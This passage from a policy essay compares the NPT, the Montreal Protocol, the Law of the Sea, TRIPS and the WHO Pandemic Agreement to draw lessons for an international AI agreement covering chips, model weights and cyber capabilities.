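The treaty's duties remain in force despite the failure, and members said throughout the conference that they supported it. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes only that review conferences should not focus on regional disputes, but Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The dispute over Iran is probably more damaging than the missing document, because it gave non-nuclear states reason to doubt both that inspections will reveal cheating in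 time and that accepting inspections will protect them from attack. Russia and China's opposition also suggests that the great powers no longer cooperate on enforcement as Coe and Vaynman say the superpowers once did.

### What carries over to AI

The nuclear bargain worked partly because most members didn't want one another to have nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan would each be safer if neither had the bomb. But Kenya would gain almost no security if Tanzania promised not to train a frontier model. A treaty that asked low-capacity states to give up frontier development, as some proposals modelled on the NPT do, would therefore have to offer them more in return. A rule against misuse is more like the NPT, because Kenya benefits if Tanzania arrests hackers who attack banks across the region.

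The materials used to build AI are harder to account for than plutonium. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as a rough measure of how much a country would need for its first bomb, so inspectors know how large a loss they have to detect. Chips are the nearest equivalent, and inspectors could check their serial numbers. However, better training methods can let a developer build the same model with fewer chips, so any threshold would need frequent revision. Model weights are even harder to track, because a thief can copy them without removing the original, and inspectors could then find every chip and file still in place.

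Nuclear material and AI models also differ in who owns them. American law made the government the owner of all material for nuclear bombs in 1946 and did not allow private ownership until 1964. Governments that signed the NPT could therefore promise things they largely controlled, which Washington cannot do with AI models that private companies own. State control has not always made nuclear suppliers reliable, since Fuhrmann's data show that they favored allies, but it meant that a recipient had only one party to persuade.

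The boundary between civilian and military use is blurred in both nuclear technology and AI. Fuhrmann cites lithotripters, hospital machines that break up kidney stones using a precise electronic switch that can also set off a nuclear weapon. In 1998 Iraq bought several of the machines and asked for 120 extra switches as "spare parts", but never received the extras. Nuclear inspectors can at least measure enrichment, since power reactors can run on uranium enriched to a few per cent, whereas a weapon needs about 90%. This safeguard is imperfect, because a country that can make reactor fuel has already done much of the work towards weapons-grade uranium. AI has no comparable figure, because defenders and attackers need the same skill at finding software flaws.

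Donors can still separate risky help from safer help. Fuel-cycle projects made up less than 6% of the IAEA's project spending in 2010, so the agency could have cut the category that Brown and Kaplow worry about most and kept nearly all its work on medicine, farming and safety. A donor providing AI assistance could similarly fund health tools and software repairs freely while supervising access to the most capable cyber models. But someone would have to review the projects in detail. When American officials examined 1,565 IAEA projects for proliferation risk between 1998 and 2006, they received information beyond the project's title for only 3% of them.

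A country can more easily manage relying on foreign suppliers for nuclear fuel than for access to AI models. A reactor can run for a year or more between refuellings, its owner can keep a reserve, and several countries sell fuel. Brown and Kaplow wrote in 2014 that no supply cut-off had ever interrupted nuclear power production. Given that record, it is reasonable for the United Arab Emirates to give up making its own fuel. A country that gave up developing its own cyber models in return for online access would be taking a much larger risk, because access can end quickly. Foreign users of Anthropic's restricted models lost it within hours in June 2026.

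AI also changes much faster than nuclear technology. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a large secret weapons programme. IAEA members approved stronger inspection rules in 1997, but each country could decide whether to accept them. The nuclear regime could survive that six-year delay because most countries need many years to build a bomb. Open-weight AI models are only months behind the most advanced models on cyber tasks. If an AI treaty took six years to close a similar loophole, by then anyone with a good computer could probably download the capability its members were trying to control.

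## What deals on ozone, seabed mining, patents and pathogens show

The nuclear treaty is a difficult precedent to learn from because most governments cared more about their security than about any incentive they were offered. Incentives mattered more in four other international bargains, in which some governments offered others money, technology, market access or medicine in return for accepting a burdensome rule.

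| Deal | Who would have refused without payment? | What did the others offer? | Did it arrive? | What happened when power shifted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone (1987, with a fund from 1990) | China, India and other developing countries | Ten extra years, and money for the extra costs | Yes, about $5 billion so far | China became the largest producer of the chemicals but still phased them out |
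| Seabed mining (1982, revised in 1994) | Developing countries that bordered straits or wanted a share of seabed minerals | Coastal zones, mining technology and a share of revenue | The zones did, but the technology and revenue did not | The United States obtained a revision, stayed out anyway and is now considering its own mining permits |
| Patents (1994) | India, Brazil and others that did not patent medicines | An end to textile quotas, freer farm trade and a tribunal for disputes | Partly, and late | The patent rules survive, but the tribunal has no working appeals body |
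| Pathogens (2025) | Countries where scientists find dangerous viruses | A share of vaccines, tests and treatments | Not yet | The United States left the World Health Organization (WHO) before the deal took effect |

### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. They destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rich countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They later agreed to stop almost completely by 1996. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year had ten more years to meet each deadline.

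The delay was not enough for China and India, which stayed out. They used few CFCs in 1987, but hundreds of millions of their people would soon be able to afford refrigerators. Growth on that scale could have undone much of the reduction elsewhere. This gave the two countries unusually strong leverage, because they could carry out their threat just by continuing to industrialize, without hurting themselves.

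In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to cover developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of complying. For a refrigerator factory, that might include equipment to use a different gas, but not an expansion the owner had already planned. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. Donors have since contributed about $5 billion, and the budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million.

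The United States had good reason to pay. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths. Even if no other country had cut its CFCs, the United States would have gained well over $1 trillion. The American share of the first $240 million was about a quarter, or $20 million a year. The agency's estimates depend heavily on how it valued lives saved many decades later, but a far smaller benefit would still have justified the payment. The White House still resisted the fund until shortly before the London meeting, fearing it would set a precedent for climate change.

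The protocol also penalized countries that stayed out by restricting their trade with members. From 1990, members could not buy CFCs from non-members, and from 1993, under the London amendment, they could not sell CFCs to non-members. Members also agreed to restrict imports of products containing CFCs from non-members, so a country that stayed out and hoped to export refrigerators risked losing its customers.

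In the bargaining model, suppose that phasing out the chemicals costs L 3, and that the trade limits cost it 2 if it stays outside the treaty. L will then join for any payment above 1, even though it may end up almost 2 worse off than before the treaty. The trade limits gave developing countries a reason to join, but the ozone fund offered more than the minimum payment because it aimed to cover the whole extra cost of the phase-out.

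The fund also links payment to performance. In 1999 it promised China $150 million to close its CFC factories over ten years, paid in annual instalments that depended on verified cuts. Donors and developing countries each hold seven of the 14 seats on the fund's executive committee, and any decision that goes to a vote needs a majority of both groups. A developing country that cannot comply because the promised help has not arrived can notify the other parties, who must consider its case before they can start proceedings against it.

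By the late 1990s, rich countries had largely stopped making CFCs and China was the biggest remaining producer. It could have tried to reopen the bargain, but it closed its factories on schedule. It probably did so partly out of self-interest, since substitutes had become cheaper and foreign customers no longer wanted refrigerators that used CFCs.

Compliance was not perfect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of the chemicals, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although no country had declared any new production. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40–60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back. This cheating took years to expose even though anyone with the right instruments could detect the gas in the air, whereas a secret AI training run leaves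 nothing comparable for foreign scientists to sample.

CFC producers also had little to lose from restraint. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. An AI developer that gives up a frontier model has no obvious replacement to sell. The ozone deal is therefore better evidence that paying Kenya to secure chips would work than that the United States could be persuaded to stop training models.

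### Seabed mining

The Law of the Sea negotiations produced a much broader package. Between 1973 and 1982, more than 150 governments bargained over navigation, fishing, pollution, coastal boundaries and mining. They agreed that states would have to accept the convention as a whole, without reservations. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted their navies to pass freely through straits, including those beside Indonesia and Malaysia. Coastal states wanted control of the resources within 200 nautical miles of their shores. Many developing countries also wanted a share of the minerals farther out, and feared that companies from a few rich countries would take them.

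The convention gave each group something. For the minerals, it created an International Seabed Authority to license mining in international waters, and a company called the Enterprise to mine on behalf of all members. A private company that wanted a site would have to identify two areas of equal estimated value and leave one for the Enterprise or a developing country. If the Enterprise could not buy suitable technology on the open market, the private company would have to sell it the technology on fair commercial terms. Member governments would finance the Enterprise's first mine through loans and guarantees.

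President Reagan announced in July 1982 that the United States would not sign the Law of the Sea Convention. He objected to the compulsory technology transfer, to limits on how much companies could mine, and to a procedure that could bind the United States to future amendments without its consent. The country lost little by refusing. In 1983 Reagan claimed a 200-mile zone for the United States and said the country would treat the convention's navigation rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

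A package fails in this way when a powerful state can get the part it wants without accepting the rest. Suppose navigation rights are worth 4 to such a state, H, inside the convention and 3 outside, where they are less secure. H will sign only if it loses less than 1 from the mining rules. Developing countries had set their demands on mining as if the United States would lose its navigation rights by refusing to sign.

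By the early 1990s, most industrialized countries were still outside the convention, and companies no longer expected seabed mining to be profitable soon. Governments renegotiated the mining rules in 1994. Under the new text (reproduced by ChanRobles Virtual Law Library), the Enterprise and developing countries should look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If they cannot get it, the Authority can only ask mining companies and their sponsoring governments for help. The revision also removed the production limits and reserved a seat for the United States on the Authority's council.

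The convention took effect that November, and the United Nations now lists 172 parties to it. Most industrialized countries joined after the revision, in which developing countries gave up compulsory technology transfer. US objections were the main reason for that concession, but the Senate has never approved the convention, so the United States is still not a party.

They did receive the coastal zones. Fiji ratified the convention on the day it opened for signature, and its zone is about 70 times as large as its land. The mining part of the bargain has produced almost nothing, because there is no revenue to share. *US moves ahead with first deep-sea mining leases* (2026), an article by the European environmental group Seas At Risk, reports that no company has begun commercial deep-sea mining.

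The United States may now start seabed mining without the Authority. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 American law, including permits for international waters. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that had explored the Pacific seabed sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, applied within days. The company expects a decision by mid-December on both an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

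Environmental groups have already sued over the application. Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) gives their argument that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration certified the application without letting the public see the supporting studies. The two leases that the government auctioned in November are separate because they cover seabed under US jurisdiction off American Samoa.

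The Authority has yet to finish its own mining rules. Its council delayed them again in July and extended a disputed exploration deal, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The delay makes the American route more attractive to companies, which weakens the bargaining position of Nauru and Tonga, whose sponsorship was valuable while companies had to go through the Authority. An AI treaty that gave small states licensing powers would have the same weakness if developers could get permission from Washington instead.

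### Patents and market access

Trade negotiators tried to prevent refusals like Reagan's by making it costly to stay out. The Uruguay Round of trade talks (1986 to 1994) produced TRIPS, an agreement on intellectual property. TRIPS requires members to offer patents lasting at least 20 years in nearly every field of technology, including medicine. India and Brazil led the early opposition because they did not patent medicines and their companies made cheap copies of foreign drugs. The United States was already using its own trade law against such policies. In 1988 it imposed 100% tariffs on $39 million of Brazilian goods in a dispute over drug patents.

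In return for TRIPS, rich countries promised to end their quotas on textiles and clothing over ten years and to reduce protection for their farmers. They also agreed to bring trade disputes to a stronger international tribunal instead of punishing other countries on their own authority. Developing countries had until 2000 to apply most of the patent rules, and those without patents on medicines had until 2005 to introduce them.

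The trade talks of the 1970s produced optional codes, which a developing country could decline while keeping its existing trade rights. The Uruguay Round instead ended in a "single undertaking", meaning that a country had to accept nearly all of the agreements together to join the new World Trade Organization (WTO). A country that disliked TRIPS could have stayed in the old trade agreement, the GATT, if the largest markets had stayed there too.

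Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power* (2002) explains how the United States and the European Community removed that option. They joined the WTO and withdrew from the old GATT, which ended their obligation to keep tariffs low for GATT members that did not join the WTO. India then had to accept the whole package or lose its guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets. This resembles the case in the bargaining model where L accepts a loss of 2 to avoid a loss of 3.

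More broadly, Steinberg concludes that WTO negotiating rounds tend to open with bargaining that follows the rules, which produces an agenda that offers something to everyone. But they close with bargaining based on power, and the binding agreements can be lopsided or even leave some members worse off. The WTO decides by consensus, a rule Steinberg calls "organized hypocrisy". Powerful states keep it partly because the discussions help them learn what others will accept.

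The concession on textiles came late. Importing countries could choose which quotas to remove first, and they mostly chose those on products that mattered little. Almost half of the trade, by volume, could stay under quota until the last day of the ten-year phase-out. When the quotas ended in January 2005, Chinese exports rose so fast that the United States and the European Union restricted them again until 2008.

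Ending the quotas also hurt some of the countries it was supposed to help. Fiji's clothing factories had survived partly because quotas held back more efficient competitors, and the industry shrank sharply after 2005. A concession to developing countries as a group can leave an individual country with an obligation and nothing in return. The patent rules mostly benefited a few rich countries. The World Bank estimated in 2001 that full application of TRIPS would bring American patent holders a net gain of about $19 billion a year.

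Developing countries later recovered a little of what they had conceded. During the AIDS epidemic, they and health campaigners pressed for cheaper drugs, and in 2001 WTO members confirmed that governments could license copies of patented medicines to protect public health. An amendment to help countries without drug factories import such copies did not take effect until 2017.

The balance of power has since shifted. China became the world's largest exporter under the WTO's rules, and many American politicians came to regard the bargain as a mistake. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body until it stopped working in 2019, and in 2025 it raised many tariffs above the limits it had accepted. India rewrote its patent law in 2005, as promised. It is still bound by that promise but has lost much of its protection against unilateral tariffs. It could retaliate by suspending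 patents, but that would invite further penalties.

TRIPS has lasted for three decades, which is hard to explain if the package failed. The all-or-nothing method produced near-universal membership and durable rules, which is what the United States wanted. It was much less reliable at delivering what other countries had been promised in exchange.

### Samples for vaccines

Distrust of that kind has shaped negotiations over disease. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the WHO after learning that an Australian company had used one to develop a vaccine. Indonesia feared it would not be able to afford the vaccine. WHO members settled the dispute in 2011 with a framework for pandemic influenza, under which manufacturers promise part of their future vaccine production. The framework did not cover coronaviruses, and when COVID-19 arrived, rich countries bought most of the early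 vaccines.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement would extend the exchange to other dangerous pathogens. A World Health Assembly committee approved it in May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to Health Policy Watch's *Country after country endorses pandemic agreement in enormous show of support*. The full Assembly adopted it the next day. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they were making for the disease. They would donate at least 10% of their production, and the WHO could buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices.

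If those manufacturers made 5 billion doses of a vaccine, the WHO could distribute about 1 billion, at least half of them free. That would be enough to give one dose to roughly 15% of the people in low- and middle-income countries. The WHO would distribute the doses according to health risk and need, so the first could go to nurses and other people at high risk. But most people in those countries would still depend on what their governments could buy.

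Developing countries' main requests included a fixed share of production, according to Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025). Technology transfer was the last dispute to be resolved, because some countries insisted that it be strictly voluntary. The final text calls for transfer "as mutually agreed", so a company that refuses to share its methods breaks no obligation. As in the seabed revision of 1994, negotiators found it easier to promise an outcome than to compel companies to share their technology.

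The exchange has not yet taken effect, because an annex must first set out how the system for sharing pathogens and benefits will work. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* explains that countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts this annex, and 60 must then ratify it. Negotiators missed their deadline of May 2026, and the Assembly gave them another year. On 13 November, negotiators were still aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

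The main disagreement is over when a manufacturer must accept binding terms. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares two proposals. The Africa Group wants countries to keep control of their samples and raw data and give access only to users who have accepted binding terms. The European Union wants to connect existing laboratories and databases, with several kinds of access and more flexible conditions. Both proposals include legally binding contracts, but more than 80 countries want standard contracts that link access to benefits from the start. The EU and other industrialized countries warn that such terms could slow research and burden small companies that may never sell a product.

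The dispute is partly about trust. The EU's chief negotiator has criticized a "transactional approach" to the talks (Cullinan 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Indonesia replied that it was normal to want to know what each side had promised. In November, Algeria said on behalf of the Africa Group that "access by design and benefit by convenience" would not earn the trust of countries that provide samples (Cullinan 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

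One way to narrow the gap would be to have users sign a contract before they get access but pay only if they sell a product. This would protect countries that provide samples, and universities would pay nothing for basic research. Scientists would still face extra paperwork during an outbreak, and the EU could reasonably worry about even a short delay.

Developing countries also have less leverage than they had in 2007. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine from that sequence within days, without a physical sample. Once one laboratory has posted a sequence, withholding samples achieves little. Pakistan rightly replied at the November meeting that finding data somewhere is not the same as having "timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access", but a company that needs a sequence quickly may disregard the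 difference.

The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left the WHO in January 2026. It has since sought pathogen samples through its own health-aid agreements with African governments. A government that accepts such an agreement gets help sooner but leaves the other WHO members with less to withhold as a group.

A similar exchange could cover AI-assisted cyberattacks. Kenya might share malicious code and evidence from its networks in return for software fixes or access to an AI model used for cyberdefense. Its offer would be worth most for attacks that appeared in Kenya first. If American security companies already had the code, Kenya would have less to bargain with, like a country whose virus sequence is already online.

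### Does adding an issue make agreement more likely?

Four famous treaties cannot show how often package deals work, because researchers seldom hear about the ones that failed in private. To address this problem, Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work*, combined a database of military alliance treaties with new data on alliance talks that ended without one. He tested whether governments were more likely to agree if someone offered to add trade cooperation to the military terms.

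Poast used *matching*, which pairs negotiations that included such an offer with otherwise similar ones that did not. For European talks between 1860 and 1945, Poast estimates that an offer of economic cooperation raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points. For example, talks with a 40% chance of agreement without the offer would have a 76% chance with it.

The true effect could be different for several reasons. Matching accounts only for differences the researcher can measure. Diplomats may offer trade terms when they already sense a deal is close, which would make linkage look more effective than it is. They may also use such offers to rescue difficult talks, which would make it look less effective. Failed talks are more likely to be missing from the archives, especially if they were brief or secret. Linkage also does not help in every period, as Poast found no positive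 effect for 1815 to 1859.

States may also break a deal after signing it. *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility* (Poast, 2013) examines alliances with buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are fighting or recently fought. These states are a hard test because allies have strong reasons to abandon them. Poast found that trade provisions made alliance commitments to buffer states more credible. Trade can give an ally something to lose if the country it promised to defend falls. But allies may also offer trade to the neighbours they already care about most, and that concern could explain why those commitments are more credible.

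*International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Davis, 2004) analysed American talks with Japan and Europe between 1970 and 1999 on farm trade, an area where governments face powerful opposition at home. Japan and Europe were more likely to open their farm markets when a formal negotiation tied agriculture to industrial goods. An earlier version of the research, *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis, 2001), explains that linking issues this way brings in new lobbyists. A Japanese carmaker has no interest in rice, but it will press its government to allow rice imports if a trade agreement that would help it sell cars depends on them.

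Two trade rounds suggest how much including an issue in a package deal can change the outcome. In *Agricultural Trade*, a review of Davis's book on the subject, Schoppa recalls that negotiators treated farming as a side issue in the Tokyo Round of the 1970s. Europe refused to change its farm subsidies, and Japan kept many of its import quotas. In the Uruguay Round, where agriculture was part of the single undertaking, Europe cut its guaranteed prices. Japan, which had imported almost no rice, agreed to allow imports equal to 4% of its consumption, rising to 8% by 2000.

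Davis's comparison covers many products but only two large trade rounds, and every farm negotiation within a round shares the same circumstances. The evidence for linkage is therefore weaker than it would be from the same number of independent negotiations. Governments also choose which subjects to put in a round, and may include those on which they already expect to make concessions. Europe had its own reasons to reform, since its subsidies were becoming very expensive. All the countries were rich democracies with strong exporters, so the result may not apply to a deal between the United States and Fiji.

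The lobbying explanation could still be useful for AI. American banks and hospitals would benefit from foreign help against hackers, but today they have little reason to press AI developers for restraint. If an agreement made that help depend on testing frontier models before release, they would have a reason to lobby for testing. But they may not value foreign police work enough to lobby for it, since better software could also protect them.

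### What made a package last

The ozone deal had several advantages, and we cannot tell from these cases which was decisive. The most important was probably that the paying states could not get what they wanted without the recipients. Rich countries would have suffered from Chinese CFCs whether or not China signed. The United States, by contrast, could refuse the seabed deal because its navy could still use the straits. An AI package is therefore more likely to last if it gives a leading state something it cannot provide for itself, such as an investigation in Nairobi.

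Governments also kept promises more reliably when they controlled what they had promised. The ozone donors could pay money into a fund, but no government had seabed mining technology ready to hand over. The pandemic negotiators are trying to solve this lack of control by having manufacturers sign contracts before an emergency. A promise of access to an AI model would need the developer's signature for the same reason.

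The timing of benefits also mattered. China received its ozone money as it closed its factories, but textile exporters had to wait ten years for the most valuable part of what they were promised, and many had already changed their laws by then. Kenya should be wary of an AI deal that requires chip inspections in the first year but delays a promised data centre until the tenth.

Penalties for staying out helped both the ozone deal and the Uruguay Round gain members. Countries outside the ozone deal lost access to a trade that members were closing down, while those that joined could have their costs covered. Countries that refused the Uruguay Round's WTO package would have lost trade rights they already had. Both methods can produce a lasting treaty, so a lasting treaty is not necessarily fair. For AI, restricting chip sales to countries that will not secure the chips would be easier to defend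 if any country that joined the agreement could get money for its inspectors.

The hardest condition for an AI agreement to meet may be that states can revise it without renegotiating all of it. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries, though in practice they have always decided by consensus. The change then binds every party without another round of ratification. AI negotiators would need a similar procedure to keep compute thresholds up to date.

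The United States accepted that procedure for ozone, but refused to join the seabed convention partly because other countries might amend it without American consent. The ozone procedure covered a narrow technical subject on which the United States expected to gain from stricter limits. An AI agreement could likewise let governments vote to change which models need testing or which chips operators must register, while still requiring unanimous consent for payments and new duties. The United States might accept such votes on chip security, but it would be much less likely to let other governments vote on how large a model American companies may train.
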